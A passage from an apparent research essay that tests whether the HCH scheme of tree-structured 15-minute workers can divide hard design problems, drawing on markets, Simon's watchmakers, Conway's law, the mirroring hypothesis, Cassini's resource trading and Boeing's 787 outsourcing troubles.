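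A proponent of HCH can answer that an exponential number of combinations is less of a problem for a tree than for an auction. There are about 1.07 billion ways to divide 30 items between two uses. A tree whose workers each ask 20 subquestions has 1.28 billion workers seven levels below the top, so each could assess one division while the workers above passed up the best they received. Picking the best is like finding the largest number in a list, which trees do well. But each worker on the bottom row would have to judge how 30 items work together in one session. A worker who spent the full 15 minutes reading could read only 125 words per item. Somebody would also have to think of the 30 items first, which is often the hard part of design.

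### Prices among people who share a goal

Economists usually justify prices by assuming that people have different goals, which Wentworth called a gap in the theory. The commenter whose housemates kept negotiating over infection risk gave an example of a price helping people who share a goal. The house replaced its rules with a tax of $1 per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The housemates set the rate by adding up their estimates of what an infection would cost each of them. Each person then did what they liked, worked out the risk, and paid the house. An outing with a 1 in 20,000 chance of infection would have cost $50. The commenter said this greatly reduced the negotiating, and nobody had to tell anyone off for a mistake.

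The same commenter's colleagues sometimes named a price for staying late or moving to another desk. Occasionally the commenter was sure a request made sense, heard a much higher price than expected, and learned of a drawback that only the other person had known about.

These are one person's recollections, and a tax also gives people a reason to be careful. If the housemates had been perfectly unselfish, they could have posted the $1 figure and skipped the payments. Most of the benefit probably came from the number itself, which let each person weigh the others' risk against their own plans without a meeting.

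Dai didn't dispute that a price can reveal hidden costs, but he added that when interests conflict, people also distort prices in their own favour, so some worthwhile trades never happen. The commenter's main point was that working out what an action costs somebody else is slow and expensive. Dai doubted that this would be a problem for HCH, because its labour is free.

Another commenter thought Austrian economists such as Hayek had already explained prices without assuming different goals. Hayek argued that even a single mind that knew everything about a small economy would need something like prices, because otherwise it would have to reconsider every use of every resource after each small change. Wentworth replied that he rarely saw this idea in economists' mathematics and knew of no proof that a system would end up using such prices internally. Nisan and Segal come close to such a proof.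 They show that honest people who find the best allocation must reveal supporting prices along the way, but they don't show that anyone will notice or use those prices.

American food banks provide a much larger example. Feeding America, a non-profit, distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year to some 210 regional food banks. Until 2005 it offered each load to whichever food bank was first in a queue, and it counted every pound as equal. It supplied only about a quarter of the banks' food and knew little about the rest, so it might offer potatoes to Idaho when the warehouse there was already full of them. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, describes the replacement system, which he helped to design. Food banks now bid for truckloads with an artificial currency, and every night Feeding America redistributes the currency spent that day according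 to need.

The bids showed that food banks would give up 49 pounds of fresh produce for one pound of cereal, because most already had plenty of produce. The banks with less food got 66 per cent more of the cheaper foods than under the queue and 10 per cent more of the expensive ones, while the better-supplied banks took less of both. Prendergast inferred these gains from what the banks bought, and nobody measured whether people ate better. The banks share a mission, but each has its own clients to feed, so their goals aren't identical. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the auctions still take place twice a day.

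### Whether a tree could run a market

Even weak HCH could set a price. Suppose a tree has 1,000 hours of computing time to share among 400 lines of research. The top worker asks how many hours the lines would use in total at a price of 64. The worker who receives the question passes it to 20 others, who each ask about 20 lines, and the totals come back up. If the total is more than 1,000 hours, the top worker tries 96, and if it is less, 32. Seven questions are enough to pick one of 128 prices, which leaves the top worker 13 of their 20 subquestions. This works well in a tree because demand can be added up like any other list of numbers.

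The weak point is the answers from workers at the bottom of the tree. The can maker knows from years of making cans how much tin they could save, whereas a worker in HCH has 15 minutes to read about a line of research and guess what another hour of computing would be worth to it. The next time the price changes, a different worker has to make a new guess. Prendergast credits the food auctions' success partly to the same food banks taking part year after year, with so much food arriving every day that a bank can save its currency and wait for something better. HCH workers can't save for later in this way because each exists for only one session.

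Markets also correct mistakes through profit and loss. A can maker who keeps misjudging what customers want has less money for tin next year and may go out of business. In HCH, nobody is left to penalise once a worker's session ends. Even with Ought's budgets, a worker who uses a budget badly doesn't reduce the next worker's budget.

A tree could attach the losses to approaches instead. The shared memory of strong HCH could hold an account for each approach to a problem. If an approach failed to deliver a promised result, its account would shrink, and later workers could put less work into that approach. But somebody has to judge whether the approach delivered. A computer can check a proof, and tests can check some programs. For most other questions the judge would be another copy, so the accounts would record which approaches the copies found convincing, and an approach could build up a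 large account with persuasive but false results.

NASA found a good substitute for loss when it built Cassini, the spacecraft it launched towards Saturn with European partners in 1997. Matson (2011), the mission's project scientist, describes the method in *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation*. The managers first negotiated a contract for each of the 18 instruments. They then gave the instrument teams the whole reserve of money, mass, electrical power and data rate, about 15 per cent, which a manager would normally have held back. The teams could trade these with one another. One team might give mass to a second, which gave money to a third, which gave power to the first. An instrument that arrived on time and within its limits was guaranteed a place on the spacecraft, and a team that overran lost the guarantee. Matson says that when a manager holds the reserve, teams hide whatever they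 don't need. The market gave them good reason to trade spare mass, which would be worthless after launch.

All 18 of Cassini's instruments flew. In *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad*, Wessen and Porter (2013) count 12 teams in the market and report that costs grew by less than 1 per cent and the instruments' total mass fell by 7 per cent from the original proposals. But there was no identical mission without a market to compare Cassini with, and Wessen and Porter had spent years promoting such systems. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove in advance that a market will suit a particular problem, and that a badly designed one can reward the wrong behaviour.

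Cassini's market resembles HCH in that a team could trade without understanding the other instruments. But the teams lasted for years and knew their own instruments better than anyone else did. The penalty also depended on a calendar and a weighing scale, so nobody could argue their way out of it. Matson concluded that the traded goods and the rules must be well defined, because uncertainty makes such a system fail. Kilograms and watts meet that condition. Before trading began, the teams had settled what the instruments would do and how they would fit on the spacecraft.

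## Whether the structure of a task can match the structure of the group

Cassini's teams could trade mass and power allowances because engineers had divided the spacecraft into instruments that hardly affected one another. HCH needs tasks that also divide into nearly independent parts. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the best theoretical reason to think that many do. His argument begins with a story about watches.

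### Two watchmakers and a telephone

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. When the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora joins ten parts into an assembly that holds together, ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

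Suppose the phone has a 1 per cent chance of ringing each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus will finish a watch he starts only 44 times in a million, while Hora will finish an assembly nine times in ten. Hora has to make 111 assemblies per watch, but Simon calculated that Tempus would still take about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

That is about twice the correct figure, as Saltzer explains in *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (1996), a set of teaching notes from MIT. If *p* is the chance of an interruption, adding a part takes 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average, and after each failed try the watchmaker has to put all the earlier parts back together. An assembly of *k* parts therefore takes (1/(1 − *p*)ᵏ − 1)/*p* steps on average. Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps per watch and Hora needs 1,174, so Tempus takes 1,973 times as long.

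HCH stops every worker after 15 minutes, so it very much needs partial results that remain usable when work stops. Suppose one session in a hundred goes wrong. If somebody can check each answer, the tree of 8,421 sessions has to repeat about 85 of them. If nobody can check them and any bad answer ruins the result, the tree succeeds about once in 6 × 10³⁶ attempts. Real tasks lie somewhere between these extremes.

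Simon used a safe to make a similar point about solving problems. A lock with ten dials and 100 settings on each has 100¹⁰ combinations, and a thief would have to try half of them on average, or 50 billion billion. But if the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches the right setting, the thief needs only about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. Simon thought that partial results help people in the same way when they can recognise them as progress. A mathematician can tell when a lemma has been proved, but somebody who drafts one part of a plan for preventing nuclear war may not find out for years whether it was right.

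### Parts that interact weakly

Simon also described the kind of system that people can study piece by piece. His example was a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building has one temperature.

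Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in an aggregate way. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to predict how the building's temperature will change. A worker high in an HCH tree would like each branch to send a report like that thermometer reading, short but leaving out nothing important.

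Simon granted that such systems are "vanishingly few" among all those one can imagine, but he found them common in nature and society. His explanation, illustrated by the watchmakers, was that things rarely have time to form unless they are made from stable parts.

This is the best theoretical support for trees, but it explains systems that already exist. Unanswered questions haven't been through the same selection. Saltzer tells students that Simon's thesis describes how complex systems evolve, and doesn't imply that a designer should start with a hierarchy. He adds that it can be very hard to find the correct hierarchy among thousands of equally plausible wrong ones. HCH has enough labour to try many, but it needs a signal, like Simon's clicks, to tell which one worked.

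Simon's hierarchies are also looser than HCH's tree. In weak HCH, people interact only through the formal hierarchy, but Simon wrote that an organisation's formal hierarchy "exists only on paper", because the people in it deal with each other in many other ways. *Complex systems* (2011), a commentary on his argument, points out that a business lobby group may influence both a government's policies and a healthcare system's strategy, so it doesn't sit inside either one.

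### Conway's observation

A few years after Simon, the programmer Melvin Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that organisations are "constrained to produce designs which are copies of the communication structures" inside them. He reasoned that two parts of a system can work together only if their designers have agreed on an interface, so wherever two parts connect, their designers must have communicated. In one of his examples, a research organisation assigned five people to write one compiler, a program that translates code for a computer, and three people to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

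*Harvard Business Review* rejected the article because, as Conway recalls, its editors thought he hadn't proved his thesis. Their objection was fair, since his evidence was a few anecdotes. Conway also admitted in a note that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiating. Brooks later cited the article in *The Mythical Man-Month* and called its claim Conway's Law.

Conway also thought that dividing up the work settles part of the design before anyone has studied the problem. The group is then unlikely to find designs that depend on communication between people whose tasks give them no reason to talk. He concluded that there is "no such thing as a design group which is both organized and unbiased". The worker at the top of an HCH tree therefore makes some of the most important design decisions while writing the subquestions.

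He recommended keeping organisations lean and flexible, because the first design is almost never the best. HCH can reorganise more easily than a firm can. Reorganising a firm is slow and painful, and managers who want large budgets resist it, but an HCH worker can drop one set of subquestions and write another. As with assigning credit, the difficulty is noticing that the first set was bad.

### How to measure a match

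Researchers now call Conway's idea the mirroring hypothesis. *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) defines it by comparing two tables. One shows which tasks depend on which, and the other shows which people have ties, such as talking regularly or working for the same firm. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have a task, and Bob's depends on Alice's but Carol's is independent of both. If the hypothesis is right, Alice and Bob will have a tie and Carol will have none. If the three were workers under the same superior in weak HCH, none could have a tie with another, whatever their tasks required.

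MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, applied such a table to software. They treated each source file as a part, and counted file A as depending on file B if an instruction in A calls on B. In their six-file example, A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. The table below marks these direct dependencies and the indirect ones that run through other files.

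| This file | depends on A | on B | on C | on D | on E | on F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | itself | direct | direct | indirect | indirect | indirect |
| B | | itself | | direct | | |
| C | | | itself | | direct | indirect |
| D | | | | itself | | |
| E | | | | | itself | direct |
| F | | | | | | itself |

Of the table's 36 cells, 15 are filled, or 42 per cent. MacCormack and colleagues call this share the propagation cost. It is the average share of files that a change to one randomly chosen file could affect. A change to F could affect F, E, C and A, while a change to A could affect only A.

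They then compared programs that do the same job but were written by very different groups. Some came from open-source communities, whose volunteers live in many countries and rarely meet. The others came from small, close-knit teams, mostly inside firms. If the hypothesis is right, the scattered volunteers should produce programs with a lower propagation cost.

| Kind of program | Open community | Close-knit team |
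|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

The close-knit teams' programs had two to six times the propagation cost. The number of direct dependencies didn't differ consistently, so the gap came mostly from how the dependencies chained together. One open-source program, the spreadsheet Gnumeric, scored much higher than the others. MacCormack and colleagues found that one person had made almost 40 per cent of the changes to it and four people about 70 per cent, so its developers were closer to a small team than a scattered community. This fits the hypothesis, but they looked for this explanation only after seeing the odd result. The commercial spreadsheet also scored highest among the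 close-knit teams' programs, so perhaps spreadsheets are harder to divide.

MacCormack and colleagues studied only five kinds of program, and they couldn't tell whether the group's structure affected the program's design or the design affected the group. Developers who can't talk to each other may end up writing separate modules. Project leaders may also choose a modular design to attract volunteers, or volunteers may join only projects that are already modular. The researchers also didn't test whether the modular programs worked better.

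The result suggests that HCH's isolated workers will tend to produce designs with few connections between the parts. That is fine when a good design of that kind exists, but the workers may never find the best design if it needs close connections.

### What 142 studies found

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of the hypothesis, mostly on software, cars, semiconductors, computers and aircraft. Of these, 68 examined whether ties between people matched the technical dependencies.

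| | Match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 studies of firms and industries | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| 18 studies of open collaborative projects | 28% | 17% | 56% |

Firms usually organise themselves around the way their products divide up, which supports the idea that work tends to split along lines that people can find. But the match depends on the design being stable. *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis*, a study of 100 components at three air-conditioning firms, found that firms and suppliers shared less information about loosely connected components, provided the component's own design was stable. *Why do product and organizational architectures misalign?* (2017) reports that mismatches grow when engineers do innovative work, because they misjudge where the boundaries between modules lie and attend to the wrong connections.

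The result for open projects can be consistent with the software comparison, though it looks like an exception. Open communities often produce modular code, but their members work across modules. In some projects, temporary groups work closely on one problem and then break up. In others, a small core of developers works on the whole program and talks constantly, while everyone else makes small local changes.

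Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools make this possible. Developers can see the whole program, change it, test the result, and undo the change if it causes damage, so they can coordinate through the program itself without talking. Strong HCH could work like this, with the shared memory in place of the program. But Colfer and Baldwin say this works only when each person can choose well without knowing what the others are about to do. The parts of a program that don't meet that condition tend to need core developers, and a tree of 15-minute workers has no equivalent of them.

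### When the match becomes a trap

The other 74 studies examined how well matched and unmatched groups performed. Among firms, matched groups did well in 21 cases and badly in six. Five of the bad cases were what Colfer and Baldwin call mirroring traps, in which a firm fits its current product so well that it fails to see a better arrangement of the parts.

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990), the classic account of this trap, distinguishes knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they fit together. A maker of ceiling fans might have one group for motors and another for blades, which meet every week because motors and blades affect each other. Over the years the engineers learn what they need to ask and what they can ignore. A portable fan uses much the same parts, but its motor, blades and housing affect one another in new ways, so when the groups meet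 they may be "talking about the wrong things".

Xerox invented the core technology of plain-paper copiers, but after rivals introduced small copiers, it took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share. RCA's engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio in the 1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with such a radio, and for years made its radios with technology licensed from RCA.

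Henderson and Clark tested their idea on photolithographic aligners, the machines that position the patterns for printing circuits onto silicon wafers. They gathered data on every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than 100 people. Four times, a new arrangement of familiar components spread through the industry, and each time a newcomer took the lead. They chose this industry partly because it offered several such cases, so the study doesn't show how common they are.

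HCH would escape part of this trap because its workers have no weekly meetings or old habits to unlearn. But a protocol that every copy learned in advance could make the usual way of dividing a problem even harder to change than a firm's departments do. Engineers at one car company used their standard methods to design an engine hood from a new, lighter steel, and the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. The methods had always worked with the old steel, but nobody fully understood why. A manual for HCH could easily contain methods that fail in the same way when the problem changes.

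Firms can also divide a product too early. In ten cases in Colfer and Baldwin's review, firms performed badly because they had split up work whose connections they didn't yet understand. When Chrysler gave a supplier written specifications for the windshield wipers of the Jeep Cherokee, the supplier misunderstood some of them, and the two firms had to start again. The second design worked after their engineers began meeting regularly in person and telephoning every day. In weak HCH, Chrysler could only have sent better specifications.

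### Firms that know more than they make

Firms often deal with this problem by learning about parts they leave to others. Colfer and Baldwin describe a 2001 study by Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt of complex products that many firms built together. The products divided neatly into modules, and so did most of the work. But the firm responsible for the whole had to keep coordinating its suppliers, and it needed technical knowledge well beyond the tasks it did itself. Brusoni and his colleagues said such firms "know more than they make". Boeing's 787 airliner is a later and much larger case of a firm leaving design work to suppliers.

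In Colfer and Baldwin's review, groups whose knowledge or contacts extended past their own tasks performed well in 20 cases and badly in none. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers like to study successful firms. Among all the studies of performance, successes outnumbered failures three to one, so the review may have missed firms that paid for broad knowledge and failed anyway.

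This evidence fits what systems engineers did on Apollo, and it counts against using firms as examples of work that people divided without anyone knowing much about the whole. Engineers who made one part could often ignore the others, but only because someone else kept track of them.

### Links that cross the branches

The sociologist James Thompson proposed in 1967 that managers put the people whose work is most interdependent into one group, then put the most interdependent groups together, and so on. This produces a tree that fits the task as well as a tree can. HCH could follow the same rule by giving closely related subquestions to the same branch.

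How well this works depends on how many links are left over. In the three-level tree, suppose the 8,000 tasks on the bottom row have 1,000 links between them. If the task is nearly separable and 990 links fall within groups that share an immediate superior, each of the 400 superiors handles two or three on average, and at most ten reach the top. But if the links join tasks at random, about 950 join branches that meet only at the top, where the worker has less than one second for each.

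The worker above two branches can carry messages between them, but this uses up subquestions. If two workers need three rounds of notes, their superior uses six of the 20 subquestions on that pair instead of two. The superior can hand the exchange to another worker, but only after realising that the two tasks affect each other. Neither the engineers who designed the car hood nor Chrysler's wiper supplier knew that they needed to ask the other anything.

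Workers could look for such links by comparing the tasks in pairs, as they could with the pieces of a year's notes. The 8,000 tasks form about 32 million pairs, which would take about 4,000 working years to compare at one session each. This would again miss conflicts among three or more parts, and also those that appear only when somebody builds and tests the thing.

Copying an engineer who has spent years integrating aircraft would help with another aircraft of a familiar kind. For a kind of problem no one has solved, the workers would have to work out for themselves how the parts connect.

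## What the Boeing 787 shows about handing design to contractors

Boeing's 787 Dreamliner was an unfamiliar kind of aircraft, with a body and wings made largely of carbon-fibre composite instead of aluminium. Boeing asked outside companies in several countries to design large sections of it as well as build them, so the programme tested whether people can divide up thinking and not only physical assembly. Airlines ordered hundreds of the planes, but the first one arrived more than three years late and the programme went billions of dollars over budget.

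### What Boeing did differently

On the 737, Boeing bought parts from thousands of suppliers and assembled them itself. On the 787, it dealt directly with about 50 partners, who designed and built entire sections and managed their own suppliers. Sodhi and Tang (2012) compare the two programmes in *Mitigating New Product Development Risks*, building on a 2009 analysis by Tang and Joshua Zimmerman.

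| | 737 | 787 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work outsourced | 35–50% | 70% |
| Direct suppliers | Thousands | About 50 |
| What they supply | Parts | Entire sections |
| Contract | Fixed price, with a penalty for delay | Partners share the financial risk |
| Final assembly by Boeing | 30 days | 3 days, according to the plan |

Boeing expected the partners to work in parallel, cutting development time from the usual six years to four and the cost from $10 billion to $6 billion. The partners agreed to go unpaid for their development work until Boeing delivered the first plane to its launch customer, All Nippon Airways. In return they got bigger jobs and kept the rights to what they invented.

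The biggest change on the 787 may have been that Boeing handed more of the design to contractors. *A Wing and a Prayer* (Peterson, 2011) reports that Boeing said it bought in 65 per cent of the airframe, about as much as on the 777, its previous new model. But Boeing had never before let other companies design a wing. The Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing* reports that Boeing had usually given suppliers detailed blueprints, whereas the 787's partners got looser specifications and had to draw the blueprints themselves. A loose specification is much more like an HCH subquestion than a blueprint is.

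### An engineer's warning

One of Boeing's senior engineers had already explained how this could go wrong. Hart-Smith (2001) presented a paper called *Out-Sourced Profits* at an internal symposium in February 2001. Much of it is about money. He had worked at Douglas Aircraft, which outsourced much of its DC-10 airliner, and he said the suppliers made all the profits while Douglas paid for the overruns. But some of his arguments are about dividing up work and apply to more than aircraft.

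He pointed out that a specification for an outside company must be more complete than one for colleagues, who can fix an omission without changing a contract. He also asked where a company would find people able to write such specifications once it had stopped making things itself.

Parts could also meet their specifications and still not fit together, because every drawing allows a small error and the errors add up. If ten parts in a row are each allowed to be 0.2 millimetres too long, the row can be 2 millimetres too long. Hart-Smith wrote that fixing such a mismatch at final assembly could cost orders of magnitude more than the company had saved by designing the parts in isolation.

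His best example is from Britain, where a factory in Bristol shipped wing parts to another in Chester. Bristol decided to take on more of the work by assembling the outer part of the wing first, which looked sensible to anyone who saw only that part. But the wing was tapered, and the finished outer part couldn't slide inside the inner part. The designers had assumed that workers would join the panels before closing up the box.

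Hart-Smith thought outsourcing could save a manufacturer a lot of money when a specialist with better machines supplied precise parts. He also described a success with the 737, whose fuselage sections used to arrive from Wichita misaligned. Boeing fixed the problem by having Wichita complete the whole fuselage and redesigning the joints to suit. Hart-Smith argued that a manufacturer should define the product before deciding who makes which part. He also thought it should station its own people at its suppliers, because otherwise it could do no better than the least capable of them.

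The engineers and managers who first heard the paper received it well, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003). Hart-Smith later told the Los Angeles Times that everybody seemed to get the message "except top management".

### What failed, and in what order

Boeing showed the 787 to the public on 8 July 2007, with the first flight due in late August. The plane had temporary parts and lacked wiring and systems it needed to fly, as Dunlop (2009) describes in *What Boeing did right — and wrong on the 787*. The partners were supposed to deliver sections with the wiring inside, so that Boeing's workers could join the sections in three days. Instead, Boeing's staff had to do work that should have been finished before the sections arrived. Bolts were also in short supply.

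Some of the sections didn't fit together, and others had faults that Boeing found only later. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Inside Boeing's 787 Factory*, in 2009 Boeing discovered wrinkles in the skin of fuselage sections from the Italian firm Alenia, caused by internal stiffeners that didn't meet the specification.

The brakes are a better example of a design problem. Crane, a supplier, sent Boeing its brake-control software too early, and the software caused feedback loops that crippled the brakes in laboratory tests with other systems. Crane later had to redesign the software again because the brakes ran hotter than expected and the heat interfered with nearby electronic units. FlightGlobal reports that Crane's budget for the programme grew more than tenfold.

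Mike Bair, who had just stopped running the 787 programme, said in an October 2007 speech that some partners "proved incapable" of designing and building major assemblies, according to the Everett Herald's *Far-flung supply line hinders 787, ex-chief says* (2007). Boeing had to take the detailed design work back from some of them. Others had subcontracted it, often with poor results.

Boeing often couldn't see who was doing the work. Vought, which made the rear fuselage, realised it couldn't coordinate its own suppliers and hired another company, Advanced Integration Technology, to do it. Sodhi and Tang report that Vought didn't tell Boeing. Boeing had installed a computer system that was meant to alert a partner when a supplier below it had a delivery problem, and to alert Boeing if the partner didn't solve it. But some of the lower suppliers didn't enter accurate information on time, so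 the partners and Boeing learned of shortages and delays late.

Boeing postponed the plane seven times, and Peterson lists the reasons.

| Announcement | Main reason |
|---|---|
| October 2007 | Production problems |
| January 2008 | Supplier problems and slow progress |
| April 2008 | Supplier problems |
| December 2008 | A strike and supplier problems |
| June 2009 | A structural problem in the side of the plane |
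| August 2010 | A late engine |
| January 2011 | An electrical fire on a test flight two months earlier |

Boeing had promised the first delivery for May 2008. All Nippon Airways signed for the plane on 25 September 2011, 40 months late.

The extra cost is harder to establish. KNKX (2011) reports outside estimates of $12 billion to $18 billion, which are probably the best guide to the overrun at the time of delivery. Higher figures seem to include other costs. KUOW's *Boeing's 'Terrible Teens' Cut Into Profit, Tax Revenue* (2014) gives a total of more than $25 billion, against an early plan of $5 billion, but that total may include the losses Boeing was by then making on each plane it built.

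The programme looks worse against its plan than against other planes, because the plan was unusually ambitious. Boeing planned to take four years and ran 40 months late, so the 787 took 16 months longer than the usual six years. If the overrun was $12 billion to $18 billion on a plan of $5 billion, the plane cost $17 billion to $23 billion to develop, roughly twice the $10 billion that Sodhi and Tang give as typical. By either comparison, giving the design to partners didn't save the time or money that Boeing had hoped for.

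### How Boeing got control back

Kotha and Srikanth (2013), in *Managing a Global Partnership Model*, studied how Boeing repaired the programme. Boeing brought some of the people together in one place, set up a central support centre, took back some of the suppliers' work, and used its bargaining power to make partners change. Kotha and Srikanth think these measures were mainly meant to let Boeing see what its partners were doing and who among them knew what, and to give partners a reason to be open about it.

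The centre opened in December 2008, above the assembly line in Everett, Washington. Its staff monitored a production system that ran around the clock in many countries and included several hundred thousand parts, according to the Everett Herald's *Boeing's integration center helps keep the Dreamliner on track* (2009). SupplyChainBrain reports that Boeing also sent its own engineers to suppliers. This left Boeing short of engineers elsewhere and contributed to delays on the 777 Freighter and the 747-8.

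In 2009 Boeing paid $580 million for Vought's operations in South Carolina, and later bought Alenia's half of a fuselage plant there. Hart-Smith had predicted that a manufacturer would have to rescue or buy suppliers that got into serious trouble, because a failed supplier could stop the production line. His prediction about profits is harder to check, since the 787's partners had to wait to be paid.

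Boeing brought more of the design in-house for the next version of the 787. Jim Albaugh, who took over Boeing's commercial aircraft business in 2009, told students that Boeing needed to understand every major system better than its suppliers did. This matches the research on firms that know more than they make. Bair said the factories for a future plane's big parts would ideally be "across the street", according to AviationPros' *Boeing May Junk Worldwide Assembly for Next Jet*.

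Some of the partners worked closely together from the start. Boeing set up identical laboratories at several companies that supplied the plane's systems, including Rockwell Collins, which made the cockpit electronics. An executive there described constant communication and was very pleased with the results. He had an interest in praising the arrangement, since he had a $3.5 billion contract to protect, and battery failures grounded every 787 in early 2013. Still, partners who shared equipment and talked constantly worked much like the engineers whom Boeing later brought together.

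More recently, Boeing bought back a much larger supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, which makes fuselages for the 737 and major structures for the 787. Spirit was part of Boeing until 2005 and included the Wichita factory that Hart-Smith praised. Boeing paid $4.7 billion, according to Aviation News' *Boeing completes acquisition of Spirit AeroSystems*, and completed the purchase in December 2025. Boeing (2025) gave safety, quality and a steadier supply chain as its reasons. This suggests that Boeing has become less keen on outsourcing generally, but it provides little evidence about splitting up design, because Spirit's best-known product is the body of a plane that Boeing designed decades ago.

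### Other explanations for the trouble

Boeing changed many things at once, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from dividing up the design. About half of the 787's main structure is composite, compared with 12 per cent on the 777. In *Advanced Skills Required for Engineering Leaders in Global Product Development*, Ayubi (2011), who worked on the programme, describes new partners, materials and design software all arriving together. Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, also thought the company had attempted too many new things at once.

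Some faults involved both a new material and a boundary between companies. In 2009 Boeing had to reinforce the place where the wings meet the fuselage. Mitsubishi made the wings, and Fuji made the box in the middle of the plane that they join. Hart-Smith had called this junction the traditional trouble spot in aircraft assembly, so it might have caused problems even if Boeing had designed every part itself.

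The strike explains much less of the delay. It lasted about eight weeks in the autumn of 2008, after Boeing had announced three delays. Sodhi and Tang think that workers' anger about outsourcing helped cause the strike.

They also think the contracts encouraged partners to work slowly. Nobody would get paid until the whole plane was ready, so a partner that finished early would have to wait for the slowest. A partner that finished on time would probably have to wait too. If each of 50 partners had an independent 95 per cent chance of delivering on time, all of them would do so only about 8 per cent of the time. According to the University of Maryland's *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026), a research team led by Michael Pecht concluded that outsourcing made coordination more complex and also allowed suppliers to behave opportunistically.

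*Boeing's big dream is the fastest-selling new airliner in history* (Copeland, 2008) traces most of the early delay to a handful of weak suppliers, which suggests that most partners could design their sections well enough. According to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, one of the weak suppliers had no engineering department when it won its contract. But Boeing chose these companies and was slow to find out that they were struggling. Albaugh admitted both mistakes, saying that Boeing had given work to people who had never used this kind of technology and then hadn't supervised them properly.

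Boeing never built a version of the 787 designed in-house, so there is no direct comparison. Airbus, which contracts out less of its airframes, announced a series of delays to the A380 in 2006, so a 787 designed more traditionally might well have been late too.

The plane's sales don't settle the question either, because most airlines ordered it before anyone had flown one. They wanted a plane that used a fifth less fuel. Boeing had sold 892 by May 2008 and still had 847 orders in January 2011, after the seventh delay. The plane's entry into service is better evidence for proponents of HCH. Dozens of companies designed parts of it, and the parts eventually worked together, although only after Boeing had put much more effort into supervising the companies.

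### What carries over to HCH

Every worker in HCH can delegate further without telling the worker above, as Vought did when working for Boeing. If an answer depends on a guess made three levels down, the top worker learns about the guess only if each worker in between thought it worth mentioning.

HCH could keep better records than Boeing did, but honest reports may still not be enough. For example, the people who design the brake-control software might not mention how hot the brakes get, because heat isn't part of their task.

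Boeing's repairs gave people more shared context, and most of those repairs are impossible in weak HCH. A worker can take a subtask back, as Boeing did, but has to finish it in the time left from their 15 minutes. Strong HCH could imitate the centre in Everett by having workers search the shared memory for conflicts between branches, but no worker could follow a problem for months, as the centre's staff could.

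The partners' tasks were also far larger than HCH's. Their engineers worked on a section of the plane for years and could ask Boeing what a specification meant. Splitting the same design into 15-minute tasks would create many more boundaries where the pieces might not fit together.

HCH would have an advantage here if it were easier to reorganise than a firm. Hart-Smith took part in a study of ways to cut costs, and found that the one-off cost of making a change ruled out about 90 per cent of the suggestions, mostly because outside companies already had the work. When Douglas lengthened the DC-10 to make the MD-11, it added short sections to the fuselage, which created more joints than necessary, because lengthening the existing sections would have meant renegotiating a supplier's contract.

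Several of the 787's problems don't carry over to HCH. An HCH tree manufactures nothing, so it can't have bolt shortages or wrinkled fuselages, and a 40-month delay matters much less when nobody is waiting for the answer. Copies of one person also wouldn't have separate interests, as the partners did. They would have no reason to slow down because they expected others to be late, and a copy in Vought's position would have no commercial reason to hide that it needed help. But the Bristol factory's outer wing would still have been the wrong shape to slide into place even if the people in Bristol and Chester had wanted the same thing.

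## How much surviving institutions can prove

People looking for lessons on how to divide up work tend to study companies like Boeing, which was rich enough to survive its mistakes on the 787, rather than companies that failed. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) mentions Auto Windscreens, a large British car-glass company that went bankrupt partly because it couldn't manage a big computing project.

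Suppose 1,000 companies each try to solve a hard design problem by splitting it among people who see only their own part. One in ten succeeds, and the other 900 close and leave no records. A visitor who arrives later finds 100 companies, all of which succeeded, and concludes that the method always works. The visitor would also have seen only successes if 900 companies had succeeded. This mistake is called survivorship bias, and studying the 100 companies more closely doesn't correct it, because the visitor still wouldn't know how many companies tried.

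### What the survivors have in common

Jerker Denrell, who studied organisations at Stanford, worked out how studying only surviving firms distorts management advice, especially in favour of risky methods. Suppose cautious firms all make a profit of 5, while half the firms that use a riskier method make 15 and the other half lose 5 and close. The average profit is 5 either way, but the surviving risky firms make three times as much as the cautious ones, so anyone who studies only survivors will recommend the risky method. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), in an account of Denrell's work, applies this reasoning to the common advice to focus on one core business. Dividing a design among people who know little about the whole could easily be another risky method that looks better among survivors than it is.

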